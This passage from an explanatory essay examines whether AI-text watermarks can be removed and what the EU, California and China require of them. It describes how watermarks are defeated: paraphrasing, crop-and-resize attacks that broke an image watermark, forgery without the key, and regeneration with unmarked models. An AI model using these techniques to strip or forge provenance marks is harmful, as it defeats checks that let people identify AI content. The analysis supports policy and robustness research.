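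The theorem also matters only when the attacker has no unmarked model as good as the watermarked one. Anyone with such an unmarked model, perhaps an open one running on their own computer, can use it to generate a new answer instead of removing the watermark.

### Better models and the hash experiment

Edelman and colleagues argue that progress in AI favours the attacker, because a stronger model can judge quality better and propose better changes, but doesn't make a watermark easier to plant. Harel-Canada and colleagues doubt that checking is easier than writing for language models, since their training rewards plausible text more than careful verification. Better models may also help providers put the watermark in the meaning of a text instead of its wording, so it is less certain that progress favours the attacker than Edelman and colleagues suggest.

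The 2023 paper illustrates the argument with an extreme thought experiment. Suppose a prompt has N good answers, and a hash function h turns each one into a random-looking number between 1 and 2^256. The attacker asks for a good answer y that also satisfies h(y) < 2^256/N. Each answer meets this condition with probability 1/N, so on average one does. If the model returns the only answer that qualifies, it can't hide a watermark, because that requires a choice among several answers.

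In November 2023 the researchers noted that models could not evaluate even simple hash functions. Models that can run code now do this easily, so the remaining obstacle is finding a text that meets the condition. A 200-token text with a choice of two words at each token has 2^200 versions, or about 10^60. With a good hash function, no known method is much better than trying them one at a time. A simpler function might allow shortcuts, but the model would still have to meet the condition without making the answer worse. The experiment still illustrates how extra conditions limit a model's choices, but it is not a practical attack.

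### Watermarks with proven tolerance to edits

The theorem does not rule out weak watermarks, and Barak said in his talk that they can still be useful for several applications. Zhang and colleagues mention keeping AI text out of training data, tracing exact copies, and making cheating or misinformation less convenient. In these cases nobody is trying to remove the mark, or the person trying will not put in much effort. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, likewise read the theorem as ruling out a promise to survive every attack that preserves quality, but not as making every deployed watermark useless.

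They also calculate how random edits weaken a token-based watermark. If the detector hashes the previous h tokens, a token keeps its signal only when neither it nor any of those h tokens has changed. If an editor replaces each token independently with probability δ, the surviving share of the signal is (1 − δ)^(h+1). With h = 4, replacing 10 per cent of the tokens leaves 59 per cent of the signal, and the detector needs about 2.9 times as much text for the same statistical confidence. Replacing 20 per cent leaves 33 per cent of the signal and raises the required length about ninefold.

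Error-correcting codes offer stronger guarantees. These codes add redundancy to a message so that a receiver can recover it despite errors. In 2024 the cryptographers Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn introduced pseudorandom codes, whose codewords look like random bits to anyone without the key. A watermark built on them can survive random errors that flip each bit independently with any fixed probability below one half.

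*The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (Francati, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) proves that no such scheme can do better. If an attacker replaces every bit with a coin flip, about half of the bits change, and the result is a random string unrelated to the codeword. A detector that tolerates this much damage must flag the string, so it cannot also have a low false-positive rate. For an alphabet of q symbols, random replacement changes an average of 1 − 1/q of the symbols, so the limit is 75 per cent for four symbols.

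A simple construction shows that the limit is exact. The provider uses a secret random string as the codeword and flags anything close enough to it. With 1,000 bits, an unrelated string differs from the codeword in about 500 places, with a standard deviation of 16. A detector that flags any string with at most 450 differences tolerates damage to 45 per cent of the bits and wrongly flags fewer than one unrelated string in a thousand. With longer codewords, the tolerance can approach one half.

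These percentages refer to symbols of the code, and a small edit to the content can change many of those symbols. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) divides text into blocks and guarantees that its watermark survives as long as every block keeps all but a constant fraction of its symbols. It also guarantees that nobody without the signing key can plant the watermark in unrelated text. The survival guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who completely rewrites even one block.

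Francati and colleagues tested an image watermark that stores a pseudorandom codeword in the plus and minus signs of 16,384 numbers that the image generator works from. The watermark survived noise, blur and colour changes, which flipped at most 26 per cent of the signs, and heavy compression, which flipped up to 34 per cent. Cropping the image slightly and then resizing it flipped about half the signs, and the decoder failed in every one of more than 1,000 trials, although the pictures looked almost the same.

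In one image they analyse in detail, 48.07 per cent of the signs had flipped. Random signs would give 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.39 percentage points, so the image was almost five standard deviations closer to its codeword than expected by chance. A detector given the codeword could have found the match. This scheme's decoder must first recover the codeword from the damaged signs, so it failed on that image slightly before the theoretical limit.

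## Whether removability defeats a watermarking law

The removal theorem leaves weak watermarks possible, so it cannot show on its own that a law requiring watermarks is a mistake. Opponents of such laws add claims about who will remove the marks and what happens when a mark is missing or wrong. Lisinska and Castro (2024), in *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short*, make most of these claims in a report for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. EFF, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, makes several of them as well. The combined argument has five premises:

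1. People can remove watermarks. Lisinska and Castro, EFF and the academic paper *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* all hold this.
2. The people lawmakers most want to stop will remove or avoid them. Lisinska and Castro expect this wherever someone is trying to escape detection, and EFF expects it of states that spread disinformation.
3. Unmarked models will remain available. All three sources make this point.
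4. A missing mark gives false assurance, and a forged or misread one harms innocent people. Lisinska and Castro stress the false assurance, while the academic paper warns of forgery.
5. The costs of a mandate exceed its benefits. Lisinska and Castro conclude this. EFF doubts that watermarks will work but does not weigh the costs, and the academic critics want stricter rules instead of none.

### Who removes the marks

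Today's text watermarks do not survive determined rewriting. Anthropic expects part of its own watermark to remain after light editing, but none after a complete rewrite that replaces every word. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* reports a small test in which a chat model paraphrased and summarised five texts generated with SynthID-Text. The detector recognised four of the five originals and none of the ten rewritten versions. However, the four originals passed the detection threshold of 0.52 by less than 0.007, so even a slight change could have pushed them below it.

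Removing a watermark still takes a decision and some effort, and someone who pastes an answer into an essay unchanged leaves the mark in place. Suppose 1,000 people each pass off an AI text as their own, and the detector catches 95 per cent of unchanged texts and 20 per cent of rewritten ones. If 800 people change nothing, it catches 800 of the 1,000 texts. If only 100 change nothing, it catches 275. The benefit of a mandate depends heavily on the share of people who leave the text unchanged, and none of the critics estimates it.

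Defenders also argue that watermarks make deception harder. The added difficulty is probably small, because a second AI can rewrite a text in seconds. The case for a mandate is stronger when nobody is trying to hide anything. EFF itself accepts that watermarks may help people understand content that others reshare without meaning to deceive.

Removable watermarks can also help companies keep AI text out of their training data, because few people who post AI text online are trying to get past a training filter. If 30 of every 100 web pages are AI-generated and a filter removes 24 of them, about 8 per cent of the remaining pages are AI-generated. A company can filter out its own models' text, but it needs access to other providers' detectors to filter out theirs.

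### Unmarked models and state actors

Unmarked models are a more serious problem for a mandate than removability, because someone with a good enough unmarked model has no watermark to remove. EFF points out that an unmarked model used only to reword marked text can be weaker than the model that generated it.

The AI Act does not exempt open-source systems from Article 50, but a company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that define it, gives up control over how other people run it. Green lists and SynthID-Text are part of the software that draws the tokens, so a modified copy can leave them out. Souverain (2025), in *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe*, describes methods that build the watermark into the weights. One trains a model to imitate the output of a watermarked model, and another adds small random changes to selected weights. Souverain recommends more research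 on such methods, which might survive some modifications of the model.

EFF is also right that a government running its own model is unlikely to mark its propaganda. A mandate can still reach the customers of commercial services, including people who use a model through another company. Anthropic watermarks text at the model level, so text from supported Claude models carries the watermark even when customers use them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

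### Missing, forged and misread marks

How much one can infer from a missing mark depends on where the text came from. Suppose half of all texts are AI-generated and 60 per cent of those carry a detectable mark. Out of 100 texts, 50 human texts and 20 AI texts have no mark, so an unmarked text has a 29 per cent chance of being AI-generated. Now suppose the texts, half of them AI-generated as before, come from a disinformation campaign that leaves a mark on only 5 per cent of its AI output. An unmarked text then has a 49 per cent chance of being AI-generated, compared with 50 per cent before checking for a mark.

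Lisinska and Castro worry that viewers who see labels on some AI videos will assume the unlabelled ones are real. That could happen under any partial labelling system, including a voluntary one. Clear wording can reduce the problem. Anthropic's help page, for example, warns that the lack of a mark does not show that a person wrote the text, though many readers will never see such a warning.

A misread mark is a more direct danger to individuals. Anthropic's mark can show that Claude processed a text, but not who came up with the ideas. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) notes that text may trigger the detector even if someone used Claude only to proofread, format or translate it. Proofread text carries little of the mark, but in a translation Claude chooses every word. A student who writes an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it will therefore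 hand in fully marked text.

The law does not require a mark in that case, because Article 50(2) exempts AI that performs "an assistive function for standard editing", and the European Commission's guidelines (2026) list translation as an example. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, argues that providers may still mark such text, and that at scale it is reasonable for them not to separate assisted writing from fully generated writing. A school therefore cannot treat a detected mark as proof of cheating.

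Forgery adds to this risk. The 2023 spoofing experiments showed that people can plant some watermarks without the key. Publicly available detectors make forgery easier because an attacker can test each attempt. But if providers keep their detectors to themselves, EFF notes, people have to send them possibly private messages to have them checked. The EU's Code of Practice requires providers who sign it to delete submitted content immediately after the check, but users still have to trust the company to do so.

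### Costs and the quality of writing

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the news site Euractiv's reporting on a dispute over Anthropic's decision to watermark Claude's text. Critics argued that any method that influences word choice must make the writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, a professor at the University of Sheffield who co-chaired the drafting of the EU code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the code exempts those under 200 tokens. The code's stated reason for the exemption, however, is that watermarks in such short texts often can't be detected reliably.

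A model without a watermark also chooses between suitable words at random, which the critics' argument overlooks. SynthID-Text changes the source of that randomness and can leave each word as likely as before on average. Google compared 20 million Gemini responses and found no significant difference in user ratings. Anthropic cites a controlled study in which people compared marked and unmarked answers side by side and saw no difference in quality. Anthropic also reports no effect on creativity or readability in its own tests, but gives no figures. Whether watermarking slightly reduces variety across many texts that share one key remains open, because ratings of single answers would probably not reveal it.

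The running costs also appear small for a large provider. Anthropic states that watermarking uses no extra tokens, has a negligible effect on speed and does not raise the price. Detectors also cost money, and the code requires providers to offer them for free, although providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for heavy use.

Lisinska and Castro also object that readers may distrust an accurate report just because it carries an AI label. This effect may be limited for text as long as few readers can run the detector. Lisinska and Castro would prefer voluntary signed metadata for all content, media literacy campaigns and laws against specific harms. Honest publishers want to keep signed metadata, but text copied from a chat window cannot carry it. The other proposals are compatible with a mandate. For example, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reports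 that an EU ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026, the same day as a deadline for marking AI output.

Lisinska and Castro give no figures for the drawbacks or benefits of marking text. The known drawbacks are small, so even a modest benefit from casual users might outweigh them, unless false accusations become common.

### What Article 50(2) requires

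Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark AI output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. Their methods must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable with other providers' methods, but only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account the type of content, the costs and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

The European Commission explains this qualifier in its guidelines of July 2026. A method is technically feasible if providers can implement it with currently available technology, so they do not have to use one that nobody has developed or put on the market. Feasibility does not depend on a particular company's resources, although the law takes costs into account separately. The state of the art means accepted good practice and excludes experimental research. Providers must update their methods as the state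 of the art advances.

The guidelines define robustness as the ability to identify a provider's AI content under "both common alterations and adversarial attacks". Read alone, this definition could suggest that a strong watermark is required, but the law requires only what is technically feasible. If the assumptions of the removal theorem hold, a strong watermark is impossible. Even if they fail and a strong watermark is possible, the law does not require one until someone develops it.

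More detail comes from the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in June 2026. Signing is voluntary, and providers who don't sign must show in other ways that they comply. The code acknowledges that in most cases "no single marking technique suffices" to meet all four requirements, so it combines two kinds of mark where it can:

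| Output | Required marks |
|---|---|
| Images, audio, video, and longer text in files such as PDFs | Signed metadata and a watermark |
| Free-form text of more than 200 tokens, such as a chatbot's answer | A watermark |
| Free-form text of fewer than 200 tokens | None |
| Mainly instructive output that cannot leave a closed product, such as a car's navigation system | One kind of mark, which can be metadata |

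The guidelines also exclude source code, including its comments. Providers may keep a searchable log of their outputs in addition to the marks, but not in place of them. They may also use a single technique if they can prove that it performs at least as well as the combination.

Free-form text has the weakest protection because it has only one layer, and the code accepts that this layer may be less reliable. It therefore allows providers to let only verified experts, such as regulators, journalists, researchers and educational organisations, use their text detectors until better methods become standard. This reduces the risk that the public will misread an uncertain result. But ordinary readers may then be unable to check a text, even though the stated purpose of Article 50(2) is to help people recognise AI content.

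Measure 3.3 of the code, on robustness, requires marking and detection to maintain their intended performance under ordinary changes and attacks, to the extent technically feasible and in line with the state of the art. It treats ordinary changes differently from attacks.

Providers must make their marks robust to typical processing. For images, audio and video, this includes compression, cropping, screenshots, pitch changes and re-recording. For text, it includes replacing words, swapping letters for lookalike characters, inserting or deleting characters, printing and scanning, paraphrasing, and translating into another language and back. Marks must also remain detectable after local changes, such as blurring a face.

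Providers must assess how well their marks resist attacks by copying, removal, regeneration and modification. They choose which attacks to consider, based on plausible threats to the type of content and the way people use it. They measure whether the detector can tell that someone has tampered with a mark to misrepresent where the content came from. The code recommends updating the threat assessment frequently and limiting how often people can query a detector. Providers use the same measures as for reliability, such as error rates, but the code sets no maximum error rate.

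The law therefore requires a weak watermark, meaning one that must survive a stated set of changes. This is ambitious for text, because the code treats paraphrasing as typical processing, and paraphrasing is the change that most often defeats current text watermarks. A provider whose watermark fails after paraphrasing can argue that nothing better is technically feasible, and a regulator would have to show that a better method was available and accepted as good practice.

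Removability does not defeat a watermarking law, but it makes compliance hard to judge. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, notes that providers will rely on internal tests until common benchmarks exist, and that much will depend on how regulators assess them. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* warned in 2025 that rules without numerical thresholds let companies deploy weak watermarks and still claim to comply. It calls for shared tests, independent audits and penalties. In its sample scorecard, a text watermark earns the top robustness score if it survives more than 90 per cent of paraphrasing tools. The text watermarks companies use today would probably fail if regulators made that the minimum.

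Before the code existed, Souverain compared families of text watermarks with the law's four criteria and concluded that none met all four. That conclusion needs care because the comparison left out interoperability, for lack of evidence, and took effectiveness to mean the quality of the model's output. The Commission's guidelines define effectiveness as the ability to detect marks and help people recognise AI content.

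### Compliance since August 2026

Article 50(2) has applied to new AI systems since 2 August 2026. An amendment gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Jarovsky described these penalties when the transition period ended but reported no enforcement action.

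Anthropic says around 190 organisations, including several other major AI providers, signed the code. It watermarks Claude's text worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit the mark to one region. By early December it had extended the watermark to many models released before August. Anthropic warns that the mark may be unreliable on some of them, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, when users change the settings that control how the model picks its words.

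The code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. Signatories can build a shared detector, adopt a standard way to send queries to each provider's detector, or add a public signal that shows which detector to use. Until then, anyone checking a text of unknown origin may have to try several providers' detectors.

### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act applies to providers with more than a million monthly users and covers images, video and audio, but not text. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* notes that it requires a disclosure that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". That sounds closer to a strong watermark than the EU wording does, but this requirement also applies only to the extent technically feasible. A 2025 amendment moved the law's effective date from 1 January 2026 to 2 August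 2026. China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, do cover text. They require hidden labels in file metadata and visible labels on many kinds of AI content, but watermarks within the content are optional. They also forbid people to maliciously delete or forge labels, and require online platforms to check for labels. The EU code has a narrower rule, which requires providers' terms of use or documentation to prohibit tampering with metadata. Because metadata is easier to remove than a watermark, China's approach depends more on platforms and the ban on tampering than on the robustness of the mark.
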